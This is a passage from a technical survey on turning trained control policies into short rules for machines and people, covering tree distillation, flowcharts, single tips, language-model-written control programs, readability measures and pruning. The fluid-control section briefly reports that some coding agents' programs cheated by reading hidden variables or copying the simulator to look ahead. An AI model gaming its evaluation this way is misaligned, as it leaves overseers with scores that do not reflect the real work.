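Hu and colleagues also retuned the tree on ten jobs where the fair scheduler had done better, training it further on the fair scheduler's recorded decisions. Retuned trees with at most 100 leaves came within 5% of the fair scheduler on all ten jobs. On the ordinary batches, a retuned tree took 194.2 seconds, compared with 191.9 before, so retuning made it only slightly slower there. Further training on the same ten jobs hardly improved Decima, but this comparison favours the tree, which had the fair scheduler's decisions to copy. They also measured the improvement on the same jobs they had used for retuning, so the result doesn't show how well it would carry over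 to other difficult jobs.

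## Rules that people can follow

A person may not apply a distilled rule in every state, as a computer would, because they may forget it, misread it or decide that it is wrong. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a software tool's recommendations 71% of the time, which lowered profitability by 5.8%.

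A rule for people has to be much shorter than a rule for machines, and its conditions have to refer to things a person can see or remember. The rule for balancing a pole on a cart fits on one line, but nobody could add up its four weighted measurements before the pole fell. A rule for people also has to improve on what they already do, so the natural baseline is how people perform without the rule.

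### From a planning strategy to a flowchart

Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, extracted flowcharts for a planning game. In the game, a monkey climbs a tree by one of six routes, each with three rewards, some of them negative. All 12 rewards start hidden. The player can reveal any of them for $1 each before choosing a route, so the hard part is deciding which rewards to reveal and when to stop.

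The game has three versions. In the first, the maximum reward rises from 4 on the first level to 48 on the third, so the top level is the best place to look. In the second, it falls from 48 to 4, and in the third, it is 10 on every level. For each version, Skirzyński and colleagues computed the best strategy by dynamic programming and used it as the teacher.

Their algorithm, AI-Interpret, then looks for a short description of the teacher's clicks.

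1. Run the teacher for 64 rounds and record every decision, including the decision to stop.
2. Describe each decision by its answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, called predicates. One asks whether a reward is on the highest level among those still hidden. The list had 14,206 entries, which a small grammar generated from 41 basic ones.
3. Group decisions with similar answers into about 20 clusters, and ignore any cluster with less than 2.5% of the decisions.
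4. Give each cluster a value, which is its share of all decisions multiplied by how well a formula can describe it.
5. Search for a formula that is true of the clicks the teacher made and false of the clicks it would have avoided. The formula consists of groups of predicates joined by "and", with "or" between the groups. Try groups of at most one predicate, then two, and so on up to five.
6. Play 100,000 rounds with each formula. Among those that come within 2.5 percentage points of the best, keep the one with the fewest predicates.
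7. If it earns at least 70% of the teacher's return, stop. Otherwise remove the cluster with the lowest value and go back to step 5.

Users can trade the rule's length against its performance by changing the three limits. They can lower the five-predicate limit or raise the 2.5-point limit to get a shorter rule, or raise the 70% limit to get a better one. If the algorithm runs out of clusters before it finds a formula that meets the limits, it reports that the vocabulary is insufficient.

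Removing clusters makes AI-Interpret reliable. The fitting procedure in step 5 comes from earlier work. Used alone, it tries to fit all the teacher's decisions, so a few odd ones can prevent it from finding any formula. Skirzyński and colleagues ran both methods ten times on each of 12 test problems. AI-Interpret found a rule every time, and its rules earned 87% of the teacher's return on average. The earlier procedure failed in most runs and averaged 20%, with failures counted as zero. AI-Interpret's rules were based on 59% of the recorded decisions on average, and their trees had fewer than three questions.

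However, the algorithm removes the decisions that are hardest to describe, which are not necessarily the least important. A small cluster of critical states could be among the first removed, and the return check in step 7 would detect this only if the total fell below 70%. Weighting the clusters by their action gaps would address this directly.

People still had to write the basic predicates, translate the formulas into plain questions and adjust the wording after pilot tests. With the flowchart for growing rewards, players look at the top level until they find a 48, then stop. With the one for shrinking rewards, they reveal all three rewards on the first level and then move. Stopping at the first 48 would save them about 0.7 clicks per round, but the flowchart would need another question.

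### What people did with the flowcharts

Skirzyński and colleagues tested each flowchart on people recruited online, who played ten rounds with or without it. After exclusions, 157 people played with growing rewards, 146 with shrinking rewards and 119 with equal rewards. The table gives the average score per round, which is the value of the best route the player had uncovered minus the cost of the clicks.

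| Rewards | People without flowchart | People with flowchart | Flowchart followed exactly | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 28.4 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 40.0 |
| Shrinking | 22.8 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Equal | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.3 |

The improvement was statistically significant for growing and equal rewards but not for shrinking ones, where most people look at the first level without being told.

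Players would have kept 93%, 77% and 55% of the teacher's advantage over unaided people if they had all followed the flowcharts exactly. They actually kept 52%, 17% and 34%. Departing from the flowchart therefore lost far more value than simplifying the teacher did in the first two versions, but less in the third. The third flowchart was the most complicated, and players first practised answering its kind of question, in sessions that lasted 51 minutes on average.

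The flowcharts also brought people's clicks closer to the recommended strategy. With growing rewards, the median share of clicks that agreed with the flowchart rose from 47% to 74%. Pay may explain part of this increase, because players with a flowchart earned a bonus for following it, while the others earned a bonus for their score. The higher scores are better evidence, since the flowchart group had no direct reward for scoring well.

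A fourth experiment, with 440 people after exclusions, compared the flowcharts with feedback. After each round, players in the feedback group learned whether their first move had been on the best route, and had to wait if it wasn't. The median score was 20.1 with flowcharts and 14.3 with feedback, but the difference was again not significant for shrinking rewards. The feedback was a weak competitor because, unlike the flowcharts, it didn't show players which rewards to inspect.

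### Choosing a single tip

A flowchart describes a whole strategy, including the parts that people already get right. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) instead looks for the one piece of advice that would help people most. Its method relies on the same action-gap identity as VIPER, which one of the three researchers had also worked on.

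A tip has the form "if this condition holds, take this action", and in all other states people carry on as before. To choose a tip, the algorithm needs a record of people's decisions and the teacher's Q function. It gives each candidate the score

score = sum over recorded states where the condition holds of [Q(s, tip's action) − Q(s, person's action)]

and picks the highest. A tip that would change many decisions without saving any time scores zero. The formula comes from applying the identity to people with and without the tip and subtracting one result from the other. It is exact only if the tip doesn't change which states people reach.

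The test was a computer game in which the player manages a kitchen and must serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Workers chop, cook and plate each burger, in that order. Cooking a burger takes the chef 4 steps, the sous-chef 8 and the server 12, while plating takes them 6, 2 and 1. Players learn these times only by assigning the tasks. The teacher was a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and a random forest estimated its Q function.

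The algorithm's raw tips named a particular burger, task and worker. Pilot participants found these too complicated, so Bastani and colleagues merged them into instructions such as "Server should cook twice". Pilot participants also couldn't use combinations of tips. The algorithm discards tips that apply in fewer than 10% of recorded states, because their estimated benefit is unreliable. It also discards tips that contradict the teacher more than half the time. The algorithm learned from the records of the slowest quarter of players, though using everyone's records produced the same tips.

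### The kitchen experiments

In the first phase, 355 people played without tips, and their games provided the records. The main experiment then randomly assigned 2,328 new players to see no tip, the algorithm's tip or one of two alternatives. One alternative was the tip that players in the first phase most often recommended from a list of 13 or 14. The other came from a simpler algorithm that counts how often the optimal policy takes each action, regardless of how much the action matters. The difference between the two algorithms resembles the difference between fidelity and return.

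Of these players, 1,317 had a full kitchen for three rounds. The algorithm's tip was "Chef should never plate", and 35% of the players who saw it reached the optimum of 20 steps in the last round, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. Players averaged 23.0 steps with the tip and 23.9 without a tip, according to a table in *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the paper. But the text of both versions gives 22.5 for the group with the tip.

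The other 1,011 players had a harder task. The chef left after two rounds, and they played four more with only the sous-chef and the server. The optimum was now 34 steps. These are the results for the last round. The averages again come from the earlier version.

| Source of the tip | Tip | Average steps | Players who reached the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 37.8 | under 1% |
| Algorithm | Server should cook twice | 37.1 | 19% |
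| Earlier players | Server should cook once | 37.6 | under 1% |
| Counting actions | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.4 | under 1% |

The algorithm's tip beat all three alternatives by statistically significant margins, but without the chef it closed only 18% of the average gap between unaided players and the optimum. In the full kitchen it closed 23%, according to the table. The algorithm had predicted from the records that the tip would save 2.1 steps in the full kitchen and 1.8 without the chef, and players achieved about 40% of those savings. The average gain without the chef is about what it would be if a fifth of the players had learned to play perfectly and the rest had learned nothing.

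Many players distrusted the tip at first because they had just learned never to let the server cook, and the tip was to do it twice. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds, as some tried it and found that it worked. More players followed the tip from earlier players, but players without any tip made the same choice about as often, so that tip mostly matched what people would have done anyway.

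Players who saw "Server should cook twice" also learned other parts of the optimal policy. More of them had the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop only once. Players who saw the plating tip learned little else. Some of the first group's extra learning may follow directly from the tip, since cooking two burgers keeps the server busy for 24 steps and leaves less time for chopping. That would still be a good reason to choose a tip about the bottleneck, because following it also improves other decisions.

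### When good advice makes things worse

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet argue that a policy that is best for someone who always follows it may be worse than no advice for someone who follows it most of the time. In their model, a person follows the recommendation with probability θ at each step and otherwise acts out of habit.

They illustrate this with a small example. A person's usual route leads in two steps to a state with a reward of 1 per period forever. The recommended route leads to the same state through an unfamiliar one, which gives an extra reward of 0.1 once. In the unfamiliar state, however, a person acting out of habit would move to a state with a reward of −1 per period forever. A doctor who starts an unfamiliar treatment and then manages it in the old way might be in this position.

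With a discount factor of 0.99, the usual route returns 98.0, and the recommended route returns 98.1 if the person always follows the advice. Someone who follows it 90% of the time has a 9% chance of taking the new route and then making the ruinous mistake, which lowers the return to about 80.5. The advice is worth giving only if the person follows it more than 99.9% of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large at any adherence level below 100%.

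Losses in the less contrived examples are moderate. In a standard problem about when to repair a machine, the ordinary optimal policy remains the best advice for operators whose habit is never to repair, as long as they follow it at least 88% of the time. Below that, its return is up to 13% lower than that of better-adapted advice. The better-adapted advice is no harder to compute, because the planner builds the person's habits into the transition probabilities and rewards, then solves the problem as usual. If the estimates of adherence and habits are right, this advice never does worse than current practice.

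The tips algorithm addresses part of the objection. It starts from what people do, changes one thing and ignores states they rarely reach. But it assumes that people will follow the tip, and it values the recommended action as if the teacher made all later decisions. In the two-route example, it would recommend the new route, because the teacher's Q function rates that route 0.1 higher before discounting. The records would contain no visits to the unfamiliar state, so the algorithm couldn't detect the person's bad habit there. Because the tip covers only the first step, that habit would ruin even a person who followed the tip perfectly.

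In the kitchen game, too, players who saw the tip "Sous-chef should plate twice" did worse than players with no tip, even though it is part of the optimal policy. Bastani and colleagues think the players couldn't fit it into the rest of their play. The main algorithm avoided this tip by counting only consequential actions, but its score doesn't measure whether people can handle what comes after they follow a tip.

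Getting more people to comply doesn't solve this problem. In a follow-up with 1,496 players, Bastani and colleagues paid some of them to follow "Server should cook twice" during the first two rounds without the chef. Compliance in the last round was 18% higher than with the tip alone, but players saved only 0.4 steps. Telling players that high performers followed the tip also raised compliance, with or without payment, but had no detectable effect on completion times.

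One remedy would be to value each action by how well people do after taking it, rather than how well the teacher would. This would catch the bad habit in the two-route example if the records included people who had tried the new route. It could also reject good tips, because people change their habits as they learn. Before the experiment, few players knew what to do after letting the server cook twice, and those who worked it out learned by trying. Testing every candidate tip on people would avoid both errors, but Bastani and colleagues ruled that out as too expensive.

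## Having a language model write the rule

In the methods described so far, either a fitting algorithm or a person writes the rule. In 2026, many researchers gave this job to a language model, a neural network trained on a huge amount of text, including program code. The model writes a control program, runs it in a simulator, reads the results and revises it. The finished program runs without the language model.

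### Knowledge and feedback in place of a trained policy

This loop doesn't need a trained policy. Without a teacher, there is no fidelity to measure and no Q function for calculating action gaps. The language model writes the program from its general knowledge and revises it using feedback from the simulator. Before any practice, a model trained on physics textbooks can write a program that pushes a cart in the direction its pole leans. Feedback then shows whether the pushes come too late. ProRL also searches for programs without a teacher, but it changes them at random, while a language model can propose a change that addresses the last failure.

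The language model needs informative feedback. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write programs for the simulated moon landing. Two methods that gave it little beyond earlier programs and their scores averaged 9 and 6 points with about 45 calls to the model. A third method, which added statistics about the episodes, an analysis of the failures and some hints about the task, averaged 67. Some of that gain may come from the hints rather than the feedback.

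With about 200 calls, the third method produced a 59-line program that averaged 144 points, while PPO averaged 214 after a similar amount of practice. An episode counts as a success if it reaches 200 points, and the program succeeded in 70% of episodes and PPO in 60%. Guo and colleagues scored each program over ten episodes, so if the success rates also come from ten episodes, the program succeeded in one more than PPO.

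### Program Distillation

Later models did much better. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) tested ten of them on 27 standard control tasks, from blackjack and Pong to walking robots. They call the language model a teacher but point out that this isn't distillation in the usual sense, because the program doesn't learn to match the model's outputs. The procedure for each task is as follows.

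1. Give the model a description of the task and a valid but poor starting program.
2. Let it run experiments and propose a new version.
3. Score the new version on a fixed set of practice episodes, and keep it only if it beats the best so far.
4. If progress stalls or the model stops early, prompt it automatically to continue.
5. After at most 30 versions, test the best one on new episodes.

The programs may not load trained weights, import other software or look up stored answers by random seed, so they can't contain a hidden neural network. Scores are scaled from 0 to 1 using fixed limits for each task, such as 0 and 500 points for balancing a pole.

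| Method | Continuous actions (16 tasks) | Discrete actions (11 tasks) | All 27 | Build time | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | | | 0.204 | | |
| PPO | 0.603 | 0.733 | 0.656 | 5.1 h | 147 s |
| Programs by Claude Opus 5 | 0.633 | 0.864 | 0.728 | 23.0 h | 96 s |
| Programs by MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0.608 | 0.884 | 0.720 | 67.3 h | 97 s |
| Programs by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.343 | 0.588 | 0.443 | 11.8 h | 62 s |

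Five of the ten models beat PPO. About three quarters of the best model's lead comes from the 11 tasks with discrete actions, and its lead on continuous control is small. PPO was also a fairly weak baseline, because Zheng and colleagues trained one small network per task, with a single random seed and at most a million steps, which is little training for a simulated humanoid.

The programs ran on an ordinary processor and the networks on a graphics card. Networks this small often gain nothing from a graphics card, so the test times don't show how the two would compare on the same hardware. Building the programs took more than four times as long as training the networks, and whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how often the programs run.

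In the median run, the first successful revision brought 91% of the total gain, partly because the starting programs were poor and left a lot of room for improvement. Revisions that changed the program's structure succeeded 33% of the time, about as often as those that changed only its numbers (35%). But 13% of the structural revisions brought at least a quarter of a run's total gain, compared with 2% of the numerical revisions.

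Zheng and colleagues also tried to separate knowledge from experimentation. They had GLM-5.3 run all the experiments and let other models propose the programs. GLM-5.3 scored 0.718 when it did both. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B proposed the programs instead, the score was 0.646, far above the 0.443 that Qwen reached alone. So the proposer's knowledge matters, but a weak proposer can do fairly well if a stronger model runs the experiments. The software the model used to edit files and run commands made as much difference as the choice of model. With GLM-5.3 throughout, scores ranged from 0.466 to 0.722 depending on the software.

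### Structure from the model, constants from a search

Language models are less suited to finding exact numbers, which ordinary optimisation can do. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, divide the work in this way for continuous control. The model writes a list of useful quantities φ, such as the angle of a leg or a regular rhythm, and a random search fits the weights W:

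action = W × φ(state, time), limited to the allowed range

Nguyen and colleagues divided the work similarly, but people did the language model's part. With Ahmed and colleagues' method, a simulated half-cheetah ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps. The humanoid ended up 0.44 metres behind its starting point but still scored 473 points, because its reward includes a bonus for every step it stays upright. Without a competent teacher for comparison, nobody would know from the score alone that the program had failed to walk.

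For Atari games, the model writes the whole program, including the constants, and revises it after each of up to 20 episodes. In Pong, one early program steered the paddle towards the ball's current height, arrived late and lost by 8 points. After receiving the record of that episode, the model changed the target to

target = ball's height + 5 × ball's vertical speed

and reduced the tolerance from 8 pixels to 4. The next episode ended in an 18-point win.

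Revisions often make a program worse. Across all the Atari runs, 72% of episodes scored below the best so far, so keeping the best version is essential. Ahmed and colleagues report the best single episode of each run, which favours lucky episodes. By that measure, their programs beat PPO on three of six games and lost on the other three. PPO had trained for 20 million steps, while the programs needed fewer than 60,000 on most games.

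Separating structure from constants also helps when conditions change. Ahmed and colleagues made eight changes to the physics of Flappy Bird, a game about flying through gaps between pipes. The programs survived four of the changes without modification. In three of the five cases where a program failed, refitting its constants restored full survival without another call to the language model. Reversed gravity required a different program.

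### When delay makes the teacher worse

A language model can also control a task directly by choosing every action itself. Zheng and colleagues explain why a program might do better even if its decisions are worse. Let C be the score a policy would get if the world waited for each decision, and Λ the loss caused by its delay. The actual return is then J = C − Λ, and

J(teacher) − J(program) = [C(teacher) − C(program)] − [Λ(teacher) − Λ(program)]

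The program outscores the teacher if the teacher's extra loss from delay is larger than the teacher's advantage in skill. In an invented example, the teacher would score 100 and the program 90 if the environment paused while each one decided. If delay lowers the teacher's score by 30 and the program's by 1, the teacher gets 70 and the program 89.

This follows algebraically from the definitions. The study doesn't measure Λ for any task, because its simulators pause for each decision. But one trial suggests how large the loss could be. GLM-5.3 directly controlled a cart and kept its pole upright for all 500 steps, which took 9.4 hours, or over a minute per decision. Each step represents a fiftieth of a second, so a real pole would have fallen before the first push.

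Ahmed and colleagues measured less extreme delays. Their programs took 11 microseconds to choose an action, a PPO network took 77, and a language model that chose each action directly took 1.3 seconds. Slowness is equally a reason to replace trained networks, such as the neural cache predictor that was too slow for a processor. But a minute's delay doesn't matter to a manager who assigns one expert review per month, so any reason to replace the teacher there must be something other than speed.

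### Controlling fluids

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) applies coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running commands, to 13 problems in a more specialised field, the control of fluid flows. The problems include reducing the drag on a cylinder and damping waves in a falling film of liquid. Simulating fluids is slow, so Garnier and colleagues gave the agents the same number of simulation steps as the reinforcement learning methods. They also barred the agents from using neural networks in the programs they wrote.

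The best program outperformed the best learned controller on eight problems, matched it on two and did worse on three. In a turbulent channel, it reduced drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the best network.

The program an agent found for the falling film measures the shape of each wave upstream of a jet, then waits 11 time steps before acting, because the wave needs time to reach the jet. When Garnier and colleagues doubled the number of jets from five to ten, the agent kept this structure, shortened the delay to 8 steps and adjusted a few constants. Some programs are harder to read, such as one for the cylinder that starts with a weighted sum of all the sensor readings.

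On that cylinder problem, the program scored slightly below the best network in the usual 80-step episodes. When Garnier and colleagues ran the controllers for 400 steps, PPO's controller became unstable soon after step 80, while the program remained stable to the end. A network trained with SAC, another reinforcement learning method, also remained stable, so the result shows a weakness of PPO here rather than a general advantage of programs.

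On the seven smaller problems, the best agent's average score was more than twice the weakest agent's. The main agent's calls cost about $12 per problem. Garnier and colleagues had to rule out programs that cheated, for example by reading hidden variables or copying the simulator to look ahead. An automatic search that rewards only the score can easily produce such programs.

### Reading the simulator's source code

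A simulator's code contains the exact transition rules and rewards, which reinforcement learning has to discover by trial and error. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave this code to an agent running GPT-6 Astra and allowed it up to 1,600 practice episodes per task. The agent's finished programs received only the observations given to the learned policies.

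The programs beat standard reinforcement learning on 15 of 16 tasks, which included battles in the game StarCraft, grid mazes, moon landings and two-legged walking. On one maze task, in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door, they reached the target score after 1,789 steps of practice, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3, a method that learns its own model of the environment. The difference was much smaller for walking on flat ground, where the programs needed 530,000 steps and PPO needed 633,000, and DreamerV3 eventually produced better walking.

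Access to the source code mattered less than the title suggests. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment without it, the programs still beat standard reinforcement learning on the same 15 tasks. Having the code improved the score on eight tasks, lowered it on three and made no difference on five. Most of the advantage therefore came from the model's general knowledge and the practice episodes.

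Some of that knowledge may be very specific. The public code for the walking task includes a hand-written demonstration controller with a speed threshold of 0.29. The agent's first walking program used the same threshold, and the agent lowered it to 0.22 after the robot fell. The agent probably adapted the existing controller. That is a sensible way to work, but it makes the result a poor guide to problems without a published solution.

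Zhang and colleagues also had the agent write programs from fixed records, without any practice. In this table, a score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Tasks | Programs | Conservative Q-learning | Plain copying by a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball through mazes | 176.9 | 62.0 | 15.6 |
| Kitchen chores by a robot arm | 90.2 | 46.8 | 50.4 |
| Running, hopping and walking | 59.9 | 80.6 | 64.8 |
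| Handling objects with a robot hand | 17.4 | 15.6 | 34.8 |

Conservative Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that learns from a fixed set of records. The programs did best where a route or a sequence of subtasks solves most of the problem, and worse where success depends on precise movement. Not all of them were simple rules. One program for the half-cheetah predicted its actions by kernel regression, which compares the current state with recorded ones.

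### When experience doesn't turn into a rule

All of these studies use a program's score to decide whether to keep it. Learning general lessons from experience can be harder. In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small language models play text games and then write short rules in plain English from the records of their own games. The models then played new games with these rules in their instructions.

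Rules written by people raised the success rate from 15.6% to 20.6%, so the models could follow useful advice. People also specified which rule belonged to which type of game. The rules that the models learned did not reliably help:

| Source of the learned rules | Change in success rate on new games |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step records | −1.9 points |
| Two actions tried from the same state | −1.3 points |
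| Repeated search over many versions | +1.3 points |

All three uncertainty intervals include zero. Ray and Goyal examined 32 of the learned rules and found that only seven were sound strategies that a model could carry out. Nine were too vague, and the other 16 were wrong or malformed, or were shortcuts.

The second row is the most interesting because trying two actions from the same state estimates an action gap. This can show that one action was better in that state, but a rule must also specify the other states where it is better, and the models often generalised too far or copied details of a single game. Fitting a tree to a teacher avoids much of this difficulty because the teacher labels thousands of states, including those where the action should change.

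This is only weak evidence against having stronger models write programs. The two models each had seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. The same small models also had to interpret the rules at every step, whereas a program carries out its instructions the same way every time.

### A scheduling formula at Google

At least one rule of this kind has been in use on a very large scale. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent in which Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program and an automatic evaluation selects the best versions. Google used it to improve the formula that decides which machine in its data centres should run each new job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine with the highest score gets the job:

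score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room, and the last two favour machines on which the job would take equal shares of the free processors and free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 10 processors and 20 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.2 and scores −2.4. One with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and scores −5.8. The job would leave the second machine with 2 processors and 36 gigabytes free, and later jobs might be unable to use much of that memory.

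Engineers tested the formula in a simulator on recorded workloads before deploying it. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that by May 2025 the formula had been in production for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google chose it over deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and because code is easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. Google didn't publish scores for the comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The formula carries little risk because it only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found capable of running the job.

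Google has since applied the method to other rules. Google DeepMind's project update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the agent found more efficient cache replacement policies in two days, work that had previously taken people months.

### When a trained teacher still helps

Having a language model write the program is now a reasonable first choice for a new problem with a fast simulator and a clear score. It is especially attractive when rewards are rare, because reinforcement learning may fail to produce a policy worth copying. When Zhang and colleagues removed the intermediate rewards from four StarCraft battles, the standard method won none of them. The language model's programs won nearly all their games in three battles and 56% in the fourth.

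A trained teacher is more useful for precise continuous control. Reinforcement learning did better than the programs on several walking tasks, and plain copying did better with the robot hand. Good behaviour in these tasks may depend on many small adjustments that are hard to describe in words or code. These adjustments may also be hard to fit into a short rule, so a better teacher doesn't guarantee a better distilled rule.

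A teacher can also reveal something that isn't in a language model's training data. In the OneMax study, the trained networks used roughly twice the theoretically recommended number of mixtures. A language model might have found this by experimenting, but nobody could have counted on it to recall it. Extraction is also quick if a good teacher already exists. Kohler and colleagues extracted their programs in a few minutes, while Claude Opus 5 took an average of 51 minutes per task.

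Finally, a teacher provides a standard of comparison. The language model's own revisions don't show whether a program that scores 0.728 is close to the best possible or far below it, but a strong trained policy at least shows that a certain return is achievable. The teacher could also help the language model write the rule if the model received the teacher's decisions and action gaps along with the scores of its own programs, but none of these studies tried that combination.

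## What the rule costs to run and how to shrink it

A distilled rule has several separate costs, and lowering one of them may leave the others unchanged or even raise them.

| Cost | When it arises |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | Once, before extraction |
| Extracting the rule | Once, and again whenever the problem changes |
| Running the rule | At every decision |
| Storing the rule | For as long as it is in use |
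| Gathering its inputs | At every decision, plus any new sensors or wiring |
| Reading the rule | Whenever a person checks, explains or edits it |

People who ask for a simple rule usually want it to need little compute and be easy to read, but a rule with one of these properties doesn't always have the other.

### Cheap to run and hard to read

*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) reports that very small neural networks running on a 128-megahertz microcontroller used between 0.25 and 3.67 millionths of a joule per decision. Even the network that flew a small drone, with two layers of 32 neurons and 100 decisions per second, needed only about 0.01% of such a drone's power budget. But that network has 1,024 weights between those two layers alone, and a person can't work out how it flies the drone by reading them.

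Trees can have the same problem. A tree of depth 15 makes at most 15 comparisons per decision, but the depth-15 trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* have about 1,800 leaves each. Anyone checking the whole controller has to read every leaf.

Even a short tree is unreadable if its inputs mean nothing to the reader. In *ReShap*, one tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man can pick action 7 after checking only whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97, and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The features are 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network computes from four screen images. A person can follow the tests but can't tell whether they concern a ghost or a wall. The tree also saves little computation, because the network still has to run at every step. For the moon landing, where the inputs are quantities such as speed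 and angle, the same method produces rules that people can interpret.

### Measuring readability without readers

Of everything a rule requires, the human effort of reading it is the hardest to measure, because tests with people are slow and expensive. In their 2025 evaluation study, Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements a computer could make instead. They treated a policy as readable if a person can simulate it, either by working out the action for a single state or by reading through the whole policy. They used the time a computer takes to choose one action as a stand-in for the first, and the policy's size in bytes for the second.

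Both measurements depend on how the policy is programmed. A library may run a network with fast array operations but a logic rule one step at a time. Kohler and colleagues therefore converted every policy into plain Python that does its arithmetic and comparisons one after another. For the car in the valley, a converted linear policy computes three weighted sums of position and velocity, one per action, and compares them to find the largest. Without this conversion, policies of the same class got almost the same scores however many parameters they had.

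The study covered eight classic control tasks, four simulated robots and four Atari games. It compared 15 rule classes:

- linear policies,
- ordinary trees in five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes,
- oblique trees in the same five sizes,
- neural networks in four sizes, from two layers of 2 neurons to two layers of 16.

About 35,000 of the 40,000 policies were for the classic control tasks and only 400 were for Atari, so the Atari results are based on much less data.

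Trees chose actions faster than networks with a similar number of parameters, because each decision follows a single path through the tree. But trees could take up more bytes, because the program has to contain every path.

For each task, Kohler and colleagues then took the highest-return policy from each class, ran it for 100 new episodes, and plotted its return against each measurement. They compared the returns with a threshold above which the task counts as solved.

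| Task | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 8 | A neural network gave the best trade-off |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | Some fairly readable policies solved it |
| Pong | 20 | A tree gave the best trade-off, and the least readable policies failed |
| Seaquest | 180 | No policy of any class solved it |

No class of policy was best on every task by any measurement. Simpler policies didn't always earn a lower return. In the moon-landing task, policies could become simpler up to a point without doing worse. Among a task's characteristics, the number of inputs best predicted how readable its policies would be. It accounted for 81% of the characteristics' total importance in a statistical model of decision time and 36% in a model of policy size.

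The validation of these stand-ins is rather weak. Kohler and colleagues tested no new readers, but pointed out that the decision-time results are consistent with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations, and that the size results are consistent with the argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree. However, the two measurements rank trees and networks in opposite orders, so one of them would have been consistent with whichever conclusion earlier work had reached.

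A program took much longer to prove simple properties of policies that scored as less readable on these measurements. This comparison included only linear policies and networks, because trees require different proof software, so it supports using the measurements to compare a small network with a large one, but not a network with a tree.

Neither measurement reflects what the inputs mean. Renaming "F13" to "distance to nearest ghost" would help a reader, but it would leave the decision time unchanged and lengthen the program, so the policy would score as slightly less readable. A test with people can miss this too. *ReShap* asked 50 people which action a tree would take in a given game state, which a person can answer by comparing numbers without knowing what the numbers stand for.

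### Pruning by prediction error

Deleting parts of a tree, known as pruning, reduces the space needed to store it and the time needed to read it. If both answers to a test lead to the same action, removing the test doesn't change any decision. Other cuts do change decisions, so the pruning program needs a way to choose among them.

One way to shrink a tree is to delete any branch whose removal makes the tree's predictions no worse. Green and Sheppard tried this in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* (2024), using trees with a linear formula in each leaf. Each action has its own tree, which estimates the teacher's Q values for that action, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. They replaced a branch with a single formula if the formula estimated the Q values better on 30,000 new steps.

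| Task and teacher | Leaves | Typical error in Q | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, less robust teacher | 121.2 → 63.8 | 3.30 → 1.20 | 19.4 → 17.3 |
| Pole, more robust teacher | 116.8 → 84.6 | 1.60 → 1.42 | 53.9 → 62.2 |
| Swinging arm, less robust teacher | 88.8 → 80.4 | 25.6 → 25.9 | −306 → −330 |
| Swinging arm, more robust teacher | 89.8 → 73.4 | 21.2 → 20.7 | −352 → −247 |

In the first row, pruning removed nearly half the leaves and almost two thirds of the error, but the tree kept the pole up no longer than before. Random actions kept the pole up for 21.4 steps and the teacher for all 500, so this tree was useless before and after pruning. An error in Q matters only if it changes which action has the highest estimate, and the pruning criterion doesn't measure whether it does. Green and Sheppard recommend testing the pruned and unpruned trees on new data before choosing one.

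### Rerunning the policy after each cut

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, include this kind of test in the pruning itself. They start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, extracted from neural teachers with the method behind INTERPRETER. They then prune the trees as follows.

1. Run the tree and count the visits to each node.
2. Propose deleting a batch of the least visited nodes, about 32 at first for the largest trees.
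3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
4. Accept the cut if the return is high enough. If not, split the batch in half and test each half, down to single nodes if necessary.
5. Merge redundant branches and start again. Once only rejected nodes remain, try them again, and stop when none of them can go.

The visit counts are only a rough guide to what to delete. A branch that the tree uses once in a hundred episodes may be the one that keeps the pole from falling, and the rerun is meant to catch such cases. If the teacher's Q function is available, it would probably be better to rank the branches by how much deleting each one would add to the action gaps, summed over all visits, so that harmless cuts come first.

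Step 4 is a *non-inferiority test*, which asks whether the smaller tree is worse by more than a set margin. Let B be the original tree's return, R the return after the last accepted cut, and Δ the margin, which is a fixed share of B. There is also a floor, the lowest return that is acceptable at all. The new tree must earn at least

the smaller of B − Δ and M, where M is the larger of R − Δ and the floor

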